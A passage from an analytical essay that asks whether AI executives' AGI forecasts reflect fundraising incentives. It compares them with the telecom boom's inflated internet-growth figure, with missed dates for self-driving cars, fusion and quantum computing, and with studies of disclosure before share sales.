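OpenAI also struggled to get the valuation it wanted. In September investors offered $1.2 trillion when the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. That report appeared less than two weeks after Brockman announced the AGI era, so the announcement evidently hadn't closed the gap. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* says OpenAI then lowered its targets because of weak investor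 interest. It had wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but now sought up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

An executive who says that AGI is three years away implies that revenue should grow very quickly in the meantime, and investors can check its growth every quarter. An executive who doesn't believe the forecast therefore risks disappointing investors well before the three years are up. But revenue can also grow quickly without AGI, in which case investors wouldn't punish the executive for giving a false date.

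### Wrong about the date, right about the direction

A missed date doesn't always deserve a penalty. Suppose that in 2024 an executive predicts AGI by 2027, a sceptic predicts it by 2060, and it arrives in 2030. It took six years, while the executive expected three and the sceptic expected 36. The executive was wrong by a factor of two and the sceptic by a factor of six, so it makes sense to trust the executive more next time. This comparison counts both people's mistakes, unlike one that counts only correct predictions.

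The strong AI results of 2026 helped some forecasters' reputations. By then, Legg's 2011 forecast and Amodei's 2024 forecast both looked much better than predictions that progress would stall. The evidence that their reputations improved is mostly informal, such as Fortune calling Amodei's revenue forecast "prophetic".

However, an executive could excuse almost any forecast by saying it was "right about the direction", since nearly everyone expected AI to improve. The excuse also gets weaker each time the executive pushes the date back. An executive who has said "three years" for fifteen years has been wrong by more than a factor of two, and the full error is still unknown because transformative AI hasn't arrived.

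### Altman's mistake about jobs

Altman said at a bank's conference in May 2026 that he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly AI would eliminate entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026).

Investors don't seem to have punished him for it. They valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March and $1.25 trillion in November, an increase of 47%. OpenAI had hoped for more, but the reports of its fundraising troubles focus on revenue and weak demand, not on his jobs forecast. Good news could still have offset a small penalty, because OpenAI launched Astra between the two rounds and its third-quarter revenue was 77% higher than a year earlier.

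Altman did face some public criticism. He told the conference that people had said he could have spared the world "a lot of fear mongering". In July, *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (腾讯科技, 2026) asked whether AI executives' warnings about unemployment had been false alarms. Later that month, Altman backed away from another prediction. In October 2025 he had said he would be ashamed if OpenAI weren't the first big company run by an AI chief executive, but he now thought people didn't really want one, as *奥特曼承认* (新智元, 2026) reported. Journalists still reported his views. In late October 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026) covered his latest advice to young people on how AI would change their careers.

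Altman's admission is weak evidence of how much missed predictions harm executives, because most people were glad he was wrong and he stood by his predictions about the technology.

Admitting that AGI would take much longer than he had said would be a harder test. In the earlier example of a company whose whole value depends on AGI, a three-year delay would cut the valuation by about a third. OpenAI would lose a smaller share of its value because it already has customers, but its investors would have a much stronger reason to punish him than they had in May.

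## Growth claims in the dot-com and telecom boom

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies built huge networks while relying on a badly wrong growth figure. This happened even though outsiders can try to measure current growth, which should make an executive's exaggerations about it easier to catch than exaggerations about when AGI will arrive.

The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days came from UUNET, a company owned by the telephone group WorldCom that ran part of the internet's backbone, the long-distance links between networks. In 1997 the software company Inktomi published a white paper in which UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell, gave the estimate and warned of a "capacity crunch". John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, and other executives then repeated the estimate constantly, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation by Dreazen,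 *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*.

In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce stated as fact, near the beginning of *The Emerging Digital Economy*, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It credited the figure to UUNET six pages later, but the endnotes cite only a white paper by Inktomi. Inktomi sold software that helped networks cope with heavy traffic, so it also gained if customers expected a shortage of capacity. The Associated Press then reported the figure as something "the government said". Within about a year one company's estimate had become an official finding, with no sign that anyone had checked it.

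Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in 2000 that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Two years later he told the *Journal* that there was "just no way there was enough traffic" to justify the networks.

### The arithmetic

Traffic that doubles every 100 days doubles 3.65 times a year, which multiplies it by 2^3.65, or about 12.5.

| Time | Growth if traffic doubles every 100 days | Growth if it doubles every year | Ratio |
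|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.5 times | 2 times | 6 |
| 2 years | 158 times | 4 times | 39 |
| 3 years | 1,978 times | 8 times | 247 |

Suppose a company's network is full today and it builds enough capacity for three years of the faster growth. If traffic only doubles each year, the company will be using 0.4% of its network after three years, and traffic will take almost eight more years to fill the rest.

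### What Coffman and Odlyzko found

Coffman and Odlyzko of AT&T estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic was about doubling each year. Backbone companies didn't release detailed traffic figures, so the two researchers started with statistics from the public exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other.

They guessed that half of all backbone traffic stayed inside one company's network, and that 40% of the rest went through private exchanges. That left 30% of the total for the public exchanges, which carried about 1,200 terabytes a month at the end of 1997. They therefore estimated total backbone traffic at about 4,000 terabytes a month.

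The total could be very inaccurate, because the 30% was a guess. The growth rate is more reliable, because an error in that share would affect it only if the share was changing. Traffic at the public exchanges and at the backbone company MCI was roughly doubling each year.

UUNET's figure had some basis. Coffman and Odlyzko found that traffic had grown about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the public online. But that spurt ended before the Commerce Department published the figure.

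They also noticed a discrepancy in an early 1998 interview with Sidgmore, who said that WorldCom's internet revenue was about doubling each year but the capacity of UUNET's links was growing tenfold. UUNET hadn't cut its prices nearly enough to explain the difference, so it may have been adding capacity much faster than customers were paying to use it.

Such growth couldn't have continued for long, and this was clear even without traffic data. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17-million-fold. That would have been enough for each of 500 million users to receive 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems that could manage at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were typically online for less than an hour a day.

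### Traffic or capacity?

WorldCom said that people had misunderstood the figure, and that it described the capacity of the company's own network. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who was then a senior vice president at WorldCom, told the *Journal* that he didn't think anyone had tried to mislead.

Odlyzko (2010), writing on a mailing list for network engineers, largely accepted that between 1997 and 2001 O'Dell and Sidgmore had mostly talked about capacity, and only UUNET's. When someone asked Sidgmore about traffic at a 1998 conference, he answered about capacity, and apparently neither man noticed.

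The defence doesn't work for everyone at UUNET. In September 2000 its chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the *Washington Post* that "Internet usage" had doubled every three months for the past five years. Usage hadn't grown that fast since 1996. People familiar with UUNET also told Dreazen that the company routinely counted capacity as traffic.

It was especially harmful that listeners mistook UUNET's construction for demand, because telecom companies build capacity, and each new link therefore seemed to justify building more.

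### Why the people who knew kept quiet

In 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers on a mailing list what they had believed during the boom. Lee (2010), a reply on that list, reproduces Odlyzko's summary of their answers. Newcomers and people at small companies had tended to take the figure seriously. Veterans at large companies had been sure by the late 1990s that it was false, but hadn't said so in public.

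Some didn't want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. Others found the figure useful, because managers who thought the internet was growing extremely fast didn't look closely at requests for equipment. At Genuity, a smaller backbone company, managers decided that contradicting the figure would hurt them. Customers who believed that the whole internet was growing tenfold a year would think that a company admitting to much slower growth was losing market share.

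AT&T's internet unit told customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, although AT&T's researchers had published the much lower estimate. Odlyzko met the unit's managers and engineers in late 2000 and convinced them that traffic was only doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, so this meant its market share was rising, but many of them seemed disappointed. The belief that they were falling behind had helped them get money from head office.

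Odlyzko compared this with another false belief of the time, that data networks were usually congested. Engineers knew that most links were lightly used, but they could get money for upgrades more easily if top managers thought otherwise. In that case, he wrote, "few people were lying, but many had incentives to maintain delusions". A false claim can persist even when most of the people repeating it are sincere, if those who know better benefit from staying silent.

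### Fibre, debt and bankruptcy

In autumn 2000 James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He cited this as proof that the US fibre supply couldn't meet demand within the next few years. By then more than a dozen companies had built expensive networks.

Two years later, companies were using only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the country, and the price of bandwidth had fallen by an average of 65% a year over the previous two years. Most long-distance data companies had filed for bankruptcy. Global Crossing filed in January 2002, and WorldCom filed in July in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) reports Odlyzko's estimate that unnecessary networks cost $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. Noam (2006) reports that the industry worldwide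 ran up more than $1 trillion of debt and its shares lost $4 trillion in value.

The 2.7% figure makes the waste look worse than it was, since extra strands of fibre cost little once a company has dug the trench. In Fordahl (2002), *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*, some analysts doubted that there was a glut. They said most routes between big cities were filling up, and blamed new companies for pursuing growth at any cost. Fibre manufacturers were still predicting a shortage that May (Hardy, *Is too much fiber not enough?*), though they stood to gain from one.

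The false growth figure wasn't the only cause of the boom. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that changes in technology and regulation started the boom and made forecasting very difficult. Odlyzko thought the figure had "surely helped" to inflate fibre-optic companies' share prices. Nobody has estimated how much less the industry would have built without the figure.

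### Who was punished, and for what

Several people paid heavily after the crash, but nobody went to prison for saying that traffic doubled every 100 days.

| Person | Position | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernard Ebbers | Chief executive, WorldCom | 25 years in prison | Accounting fraud |
| Scott Sullivan | Finance chief, WorldCom | Five years in prison | Accounting fraud |
| Joseph Nacchio | Chief executive, Qwest | Six years in prison, later slightly reduced | Insider trading |
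| Gary Winnick | Founder, Global Crossing | No charges; paid $55 million towards a settlement | Lawsuits by investors and employees |
| Jack Grubman | Analyst, Salomon Smith Barney | $15 million and a lifetime ban from the industry | Misleading research |
| Henry Blodget | Analyst, Merrill Lynch | $4 million and a lifetime ban from the industry | Misleading research |

WorldCom recorded everyday costs, such as fees for using other companies' lines, as long-term investments. This made it look far more profitable than it was, and the false entries eventually totaled about $11 billion. The crime was falsifying the accounts, though promises of fast growth may have contributed to it by creating expectations that the company couldn't meet honestly.

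Nacchio came closest to being punished for a forecast. Qwest had published ambitious revenue targets, and the jury found that he sold $52 million of shares while knowing the company would probably miss those targets. It would have been legal for him to keep his shares and be wrong about the revenue. By the same logic, if an AI executive privately expects AGI much later than the company has told investors, selling shares may be a greater legal risk than repeating the company's date.

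### Analysts who doubted what they recommended

Grubman was the best-known telecom analyst of the boom. Investors relied on his advice about companies that were paying his bank to raise money. In April 1998, shortly after Level 3 went public, he wrote that bandwidth was like an attic, because people would fill however much they had.

Data from a link between Switzerland and the United States suggest otherwise. Odlyzko found that the link's capacity grew by 165% a year between 1996 and 2001, but its traffic grew by only 88% a year. When the operators tripled the capacity at the end of 1998, traffic spurted only briefly. Level 3's shares later lost more than 95% of their value.

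In April 2003, ten investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their pursuit of banking business had influenced their research. The regulators had emails in which Blodget called one internet company "a piece of junk" while Merrill Lynch was recommending its shares, and Grubman complained that his bank's dealmakers resisted his attempts to downgrade their clients. Both men settled without admitting or denying the charges.

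Many honest analysts were equally wrong about these shares. The emails mattered because they showed that Blodget and Grubman had privately doubted companies their banks were recommending. Nobody has found similar messages in which heads of AI companies give colleagues much later dates for AGI than they give the public.

### Paying for a name

Investors didn't always need an analyst to persuade them. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 companies that took internet-style names, usually ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. It measured their abnormal returns, the part of a share price change that wider market movements don't explain.

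Over the ten days around the announcement of the new name, the average abnormal return was about 74%, or roughly an extra $74 million for a company worth $100 million. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much on the internet, which suggests that investors were paying for the name itself rather than treating it as a sign that the company was moving into a promising business. The shares didn't fall back in the following months, although this was before the crash.

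This is good evidence that investors can overpay for a mere association with a popular technology. It is more relevant to a small company that adds "AI" to its name than to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose investors were buying into companies with large and fast-growing sales.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The many people who repeated the growth figure all got it from UUNET, but the repetition made it seem well supported. A forecast of AGI could spread in the same way. In 2025, Anthropic sent the White House a forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. If officials quoted that date, later readers could easily mistake it for the government's own estimate.

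An AI executive may also have Genuity's reason for keeping quiet. If rivals say that AGI is two years away, a laboratory that says ten may look as if it has fallen behind. Such silence would make the leading companies seem to agree more than they do, though there is no direct evidence that it happens.

However, outsiders can measure much more about AI in 2026 than they could about internet traffic in 1998. Anthropic's prospectus shows how much its customers pay, and anyone can test its models. This is the main reason to think the AI boom has a firmer basis.

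Investors may not use such figures well even when they have them, and the figures may be false, as WorldCom's audited accounts were. Coffman and Odlyzko published their estimate about two years before telecom shares collapsed, yet Crowe was still citing the old figure in late 2000.

Some claims about AI are as hard to check as UUNET's was. For example, only Anthropic can verify what share of its code Claude writes, and that share may be a poor measure of research progress, just as network capacity was a poor measure of traffic.

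The shortage of AI chips in 2026 is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a later glut. Internet companies were short of capacity in 1997, and some engineers told Odlyzko that this was partly why traffic growth slowed that year. A surge of building followed, and the glut became obvious only after companies had borrowed the money and laid the fibre.

The people who expected the internet to transform the economy were right. Even at the true rate, internet traffic was growing about ten times as fast as telephone traffic. The Commerce Department reported in 1998 that a billion people might be online by 2005, which was about right. Amazon sold $148 million of books in 1997, and its yearly sales passed $600 billion in 2024. But anyone who bought Amazon shares at their December 1999 peak lost more than 90% within two years and needed about ten years to break even.

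At the true rate, traffic took about eleven years to grow as much as UUNET's figure implied it would in three. Many of the network companies couldn't wait that long, because they had borrowed to build. Similarly, if an AI company borrows on the expectation of AGI in three years and it takes eleven, the company could go bankrupt long before AGI arrives.

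## Self-driving cars, fusion and quantum computing

Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009 and could afford to fund it from advertising revenue for eleven years. In October 2020 the business, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Executives at other companies had promised such services much sooner, and several of those companies gave up.

Self-driving cars, fusion power and quantum computers have all taken much longer to develop than the few years people predicted. These predictions are more similar to AGI forecasts than claims about internet traffic are, because executives were predicting when a technology would exist, not describing how fast the use of an existing one was growing.

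### Promises about self-driving cars

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began some rides without a supervisor in Austin in January 2026 |
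| Ford, 2016 | Driverless cars for ride services in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| Uber, internal plan, 2016 | 75,000 self-driving cars by 2019 | Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020 |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
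| General Motors, 2017 | A driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had about 1,300 in December 2026 |
| Musk, July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Tesla served two areas, with staff in the cars |

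All of these dates were too early, some by much more than others. Brin expected five years and it took eight. Musk expected two years in 2015 and it took ten, and even then only in part of one city. According to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, he said in February 2018 that the drive across the country was three to six months away, and in November that full self-driving would probably come in 2019. He made similar predictions almost every year until 2025, a much clearer case of a predicted date being repeatedly pushed back than anything in the record of AGI forecasts.

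Uber's figure is the best evidence of whether companies believed their own forecasts, because it comes from a plan that Uber never meant to publish and a court later unsealed. The plan was as optimistic as anything Uber's rivals said in public, which is evidence against deliberate exaggeration. Someone may still have inflated the figure to win a bigger budget, as telecom engineers did with the false figure for internet growth.

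Argo and Cruise closed for different reasons. Ford stopped funding Argo in 2022 because it decided that profitable self-driving cars were still a long way off. Cruise had a working service in San Francisco, but in October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked down, and California suspended its permits. GM gave up on Cruise after spending more than $10 billion on it, while Waymo was already growing quickly.

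### Tesla's million robotaxis

On 22 April 2019 Tesla held an "Autonomy Day" for investors. Musk said he felt very confident that Tesla would have robotaxis the next year, and that more than a million would be on the road. Owners would add their own cars to the service, and Tesla estimated that each car would earn $30,000 a year. Asked about some of the figures, Musk said, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there", according to The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019). The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s roadmap for Tesla robo-taxis in 2020 is riddled with potholes* (2019) reported that he also admitted he was sometimes late. Tesla's shares fell 3.9% that day, and Fortune (2019) called investors "clearly skeptical".

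Two days later Tesla reported a quarterly loss of $702 million. Deliveries had fallen by a record amount, and the company had just repaid a large debt, which left it with $2.2 billion in cash, $1.5 billion less than at the start of the year.

Musk also changed the promise so that it no longer required the cars to drive themselves. In Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2019 Earnings Call* (2019), he said he expected a million robotaxis in 2020 "with the hardware necessary for full self-driving". Tesla already had more than 400,000 cars on the road and expected to deliver 90,000 to 100,000 in the next quarter. At that rate, it would have about a million by the end of 2020 even if it made no progress on the software.

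Musk had said several times in 2018 that Tesla wouldn't need to raise more money. On the April call he conceded that "there is merit to the idea" of raising it (Fortune, 2019), and on 2 May Tesla filed to sell about $2 billion of shares and convertible notes (loans that lenders can exchange for shares).

The banks running the sale held a call for investors that morning. Two people on the call told Bloomberg (2019) that Musk described self-driving as the key to making Tesla a "half-trillion dollar" company. Tesla was then worth about $42 billion. He also said its cars would be worth $150,000 to $250,000 each within three years, according to the International Business Times. Electrek, citing CNBC, reported that he called the existing businesses, including electric cars, a mere backstop for the company's value.

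Demand was strong, and Tesla enlarged the sale the next day. It raised $2.4 billion after costs, according to Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2019 2Q* (2019).

### Did Musk choose the date to sell shares?

The investor call is one of the most direct links in the public record between a timeline claim and fundraising. Tesla was short of cash, and its chief executive told investors he hoped to raise money from that self-driving cars would make the company twelve times as valuable.

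But Musk had already predicted full self-driving for 2019 in November 2018, so he didn't invent the date for the sale. Throughout that year, he was telling investors that Tesla needed no more capital. The event also seems to have begun for a different reason. In the transcript of its opening (Tesla, 2019), the head of investor relations recalls telling executives about three months earlier that outsiders underrated Tesla's self-driving work more than anything else about the company. Tesla clearly wanted to change investors' minds, but that was before it knew how bad the first quarter would be.

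It is also unclear whether the promise helped. Tesla's shares fell from about $263 on Autonomy Day to $239 on 30 April, and recovered only after the company announced the sale. The bad results came out between those two dates, so we can't isolate the promise's effect. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, told clients that the sale was good for Tesla because it dealt with "very real investor worries" (Fortune (2019)). Some buyers may have cared more about whether Tesla would survive than about robotaxis.

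The written offer was much more modest than the call. The summary in Tesla's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2019), dated the same day, describes cars, solar panels, batteries and new factories, but doesn't mention a robotaxi service. Lawyers may have preferred it that way, as they probably did with Anthropic's prospectus. But Tesla had been listed since 2010, so unlike Anthropic, it could have used the safe harbor to protect a predicted date.

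Musk raised his own purchase in the offering from $10 million to $25 million. An analyst quoted by Krisher (2019), in *Musk doubles down on investment as Tesla raises capital goal*, said that he had "put his own skin in the game". But the purchase was small compared with the stake he already held, about 20% of Tesla, worth more than $8 billion. He would have had to buy roughly $170 million of the new shares to keep his percentage. His existing stake is better evidence that he believed in the company, though it doesn't show that he believed in the 2020 date.

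In November 2020 Tesla's value passed $500 billion, though it had no robotaxis. Investors who had paid $243 a share in the offering had made more than eleven times their money, so they had little reason to hold the missed date against Musk. Other investors sued over his dates and lost. In April 2024 Tesla's software still needed a human supervisor, and Musk was still telling investors to think of the company "almost entirely in terms of solving autonomy", as Fortune (2024) reported.

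### Who runs driverless taxis now

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. It calculates that in 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injuries, and 95% fewer causing serious injuries, than comparable human drivers would have had. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua (2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) that such figures are hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the miles come from older versions. He also pointed out that remote staff still help the cars when they have problems.

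On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a stretch of freeway that was closed for construction. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo stopped its freeway rides in other states as well (ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026)). Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026)), and its cars still run on city streets. It had already suspended freeway rides in May after similar incidents, so the corrections it made that summer evidently hadn't worked.

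Tesla now carries passengers without a supervisor in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. In early December it announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't say whether this included supervised driving. It probably did, since the unsupervised total was only about 3.3 million in October. The fleet is growing fast, but its 1,300-plus vehicles are about 0.1% of the number Musk promised for 2020. The pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for him in 2025 includes a target of a million robotaxis, so he has a reason to build them as well as predict them.

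Driverless taxis arrived years late, and first from a company that had promised less than Tesla. Anyone who concluded from Musk's record that they were a fantasy, or from his confidence that Tesla would be first, would have been wrong. Similarly, if Altman's or Amodei's dates turn out to be too early, their own laboratories or another may still build AGI soon afterwards.

Google had also made an over-optimistic promise, and its main advantages were an early start and a parent company that could pay for a decade of losses, so its example doesn't show that quiet companies usually win.

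### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, as the sun does. A claim of "net energy" from fusion can mean very different things. In December 2022, scientists at the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules out. That was a net gain over the laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Net electricity is a much stricter standard, because the machine has to produce more electricity than it uses.

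Helion, an American fusion company, chose the strict standard when it said in 2021 that Polaris, its next prototype, would demonstrate net electricity in 2024. Polaris only began operating that December and did not produce net electricity by the end of the year. A few weeks later Helion raised $425 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion. In February 2026 it reported that Polaris had heated its fuel to 150 million degrees Celsius, which is progress towards net electricity but not a demonstration of it.

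In 2023 Helion also signed a contract to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028, reaching at least 50 megawatts after a year, and said it would owe penalties if it failed. The contract is better evidence than an interview that Helion believes its own forecast, but how much better depends on the size of the penalties, which the companies haven't disclosed. If the penalties were $20 million, and the prestige of the contract helped Helion raise $425 million, signing would have been worthwhile even if Helion seriously doubted it could deliver by 2028. Microsoft risks little, since it can buy electricity elsewhere.

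Altman, one of Helion's main backers, put $375 million of his own money into the company in 2021 and chaired its board. The investment suggests that his optimism about technology isn't just something he says to sell OpenAI. Investors in that round provided $500 million at once and promised another $1.7 billion if Helion reached agreed milestones, so Helion could not have obtained the rest just by exaggerating its progress.

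Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT, has fallen less far behind schedule. When it raised $1.8 billion in 2021, it expected that by 2025 its test machine, SPARC, would produce more fusion energy than it took to heat the fuel. As of early 2026, it planned to switch SPARC on in 2027. If SPARC reaches that goal the same year, it will have taken six years instead of four. The company raised another $863 million in August 2025, when it was already clear that it would miss the original date.

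The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, has asked companies since 2021 when fusion will first supply a grid. Most said the 2030s in the first survey, and most still said so in 2025. Over those four years, the total that companies reported raising grew from about $1.9 billion to $9.8 billion. If the need for money influenced forecasts, we might expect the dates to have moved earlier as companies competed for it, but they stayed roughly the same. However, the companies had already chosen a decade close enough to interest investors and too far away for anyone to check the forecasts.

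### Quantum computing

A quantum computer calculates with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. It could in principle solve some problems, such as simulating molecules, that ordinary computers can't. But errors are frequent in qubits, so engineers expect to need many physical qubits for each reliable, or "logical", qubit.

In 2020 IBM published a roadmap that set targets of 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023, and it met all three. Few technology companies have a better record of public predictions, but none of these machines was of much commercial use, because the extra qubits still made too many errors. People can mistake a growing number of qubits for growing usefulness, much as they mistook UUNET's capacity for demand. IBM's later target of 200 logical qubits by 2029 is harder to reach and more relevant to what customers want.

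The best evidence that investors respond to predictions about when a technology will arrive comes from quantum computing. On 7 January 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told financial analysts that 15 years would be early for "very useful" quantum computers, 30 would be late, and many people would believe 20. The next day, shares in IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave, three listed quantum companies, fell by between 36% and 45%.

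We would expect a 40% fall if investors wanted a return of 15% a year and now had to wait just under four years longer for the same payoff. The companies had very little revenue, so most of their value depended on that payoff. AI companies with billions of dollars in sales should be less sensitive to such a delay. The quantum shares had also soared in the previous two months (Rigetti's more than tenfold), so it may not have taken much to frighten investors into selling.

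Huang had a financial stake in the question, since Nvidia sells the ordinary computers that quantum machines might one day replace for some work. D-Wave's chief executive, Alan Baratz, who called him "dead wrong", had even more at stake. In March Huang invited quantum executives to a conference to explain why he was mistaken, and in June he said that the field was reaching an inflection point. By autumn all three shares were higher than before his remark.

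Quantum computing companies sold shares while prices were high. D-Wave had sold $400 million of shares by July 2025, and Rigetti sold $350 million that June. IonQ, which had revenue of $43 million in 2024, raised $2 billion in October 2025. Selling at high prices makes sense whether or not executives believe their own roadmaps, because a company needs money either to build useful machines soon or to survive until it can build them later.

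### Comparing the three

| | A result outsiders can check | Who has paid | Have the dates become more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | A paying passenger in a car with no driver | Large parent companies, and Tesla's shareholders and customers | Yes for launches a few months away, no for large fleets |
| Fusion | More electricity out than in | Private investors, some paying only for results | Too early to know; the main prototypes are late |
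| Quantum computing | The number of qubits, but not how useful they are | Large technology companies and buyers of shares | Yes for numbers of qubits, unknown for useful machines |

Musk's recent predictions about Tesla have been fairly accurate when his engineers had nearly finished the work and far too optimistic otherwise, though his interests were the same in both cases. In June 2025 he tentatively said that the company's first robotaxi rides would start on the 22nd, and they did, with a supervisor in each car. In January 2026 he said that production of the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, would start in April, and it did, though very slowly. Also in January, he predicted that Tesla would have fully autonomous vehicles in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of the year. With weeks to go, it offers unsupervised rides only in parts of two states, which together have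 about 16% of the country's population.

AGI is most like a "very useful" quantum computer, because people will disagree about whether either has arrived. In both self-driving and quantum computing, forecasts became more reliable when executives named something specific that was nearly finished. That is a reason to trust AI executives more about their next model than about AGI.

Companies that miss their predicted dates rarely lose their funding. Tesla, Helion and Commonwealth Fusion all raised large sums after missing dates or when they were plainly about to miss them. Argo and Cruise did lose their funding, but each depended on one or two car makers that could shut it down with a single decision. An AI laboratory with many investors and growing sales is in a stronger position than either was.

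### The technologies people forget

Executives' dates for self-driving cars, fusion and quantum computing look terrible, but these technologies are famous examples because they kept people waiting. When a technology arrives on time, people soon treat it as an ordinary product and forget the promises made about it.

Suppose executives promise 100 technologies within five years, and 50 arrive on time. Critics later remember 42 of the 100 as hype, of which 40 were late and two arrived on time but disappointed people in other ways. Anyone who studies only those 42 will find that about 95% were late and may conclude that executives are nearly always wrong, although only half of the 100 were late.

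Solar power is the best-known case of the opposite mistake, a forecast that was too low. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, and the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that in 2016. Greenpeace, which was campaigning for renewable energy, had made more accurate forecasts than the official experts. Its interest in solar power was a reason to check its forecasts, but anyone who ignored them and relied on the official ones would have expected too little growth.

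The Human Genome Project also finished early. Its leaders planned to complete it by 2005 and in 2003 announced that they had. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict how well AI models would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters, who had no AI products to sell, expected the best model to score about 13% by June 2022, but it scored 50%.

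But a defender of Amodei who cites only successes, such as solar power, is just as misleading as a critic who cites only failures, such as fusion.

A fairer method is to check every prediction on a list made before the results were known. Richard Albright did this in 2002 with 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had thought very likely by 2000. Fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. If AI develops like other computing technologies, cars and power stations may be the wrong comparison, and the dates AI executives predict may deserve more trust than Musk's record suggests. This evidence is limited because Kahn and Wiener had no shares to sell, and nobody seems to have made a similar list of predictions by executives who did.

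## Do the claims move with audience and timing?

If self-interest shapes what executives say about AGI, their forecasts should change when their interests change. Critics can look for this before anyone knows whether the forecasts are right. They can compare forecasts made around fundraising with those made at other times, public statements with private ones, and executives' forecasts with those of people who have less to gain. They can also check whether a predicted date keeps moving back.

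### Publicity before share sales

The closest existing study, Lang and Lundholm's *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (2000), is about listed companies that were selling more shares, not about AI. Starting six months before the sale, the companies published much more information, especially the kinds they had most choice about. The increase tended to be largest where existing shareholders were also selling.

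Share prices rose before the share sale whether or not a company had increased its publicity. When the sale was announced, prices fell only slightly at companies whose publicity had stayed steady, but fell much further and kept falling at companies that had increased it. Lang and Lundholm concluded that the extra publicity may have been hype and may have helped the companies sell their shares for more.

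However, the companies didn't make more forecasts. Securities law discouraged forward-looking statements before a sale, so the companies increased only legally safer publicity. The sample was also small, with 41 industrial companies in 1992.

In 2005 the SEC relaxed those restrictions. *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* (Shroff, Sun and colleagues, 2013) found that companies then issued about 36% more forecasts and 17% more press releases before share sales, and that a larger proportion of these disclosures was good news. If companies had been hyping their shares, the shares of those with the most good news should have done badly later. Shroff and colleagues found no sign of that, but they warn that their sample was too small to rule it out. Companies evidently forecast more before a sale when the law lets them, but the extra forecasts aren't necessarily misleading.

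Nobody seems to have published a study of this kind on AI executives. Belsunces Gonçalves linked their timelines to funding cycles but didn't test the link. Researchers couldn't yet repeat the share-price part for Anthropic, because by early December 2026 its shares had traded for only about two weeks.

### Forecasts around fundraising

To test whether a company's claims change when it is raising money, we have to compare them with its claims from periods when it isn't, and Anthropic has had few such periods. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* lists four private rounds in 15 months, and the public offering followed within six months of the last round.

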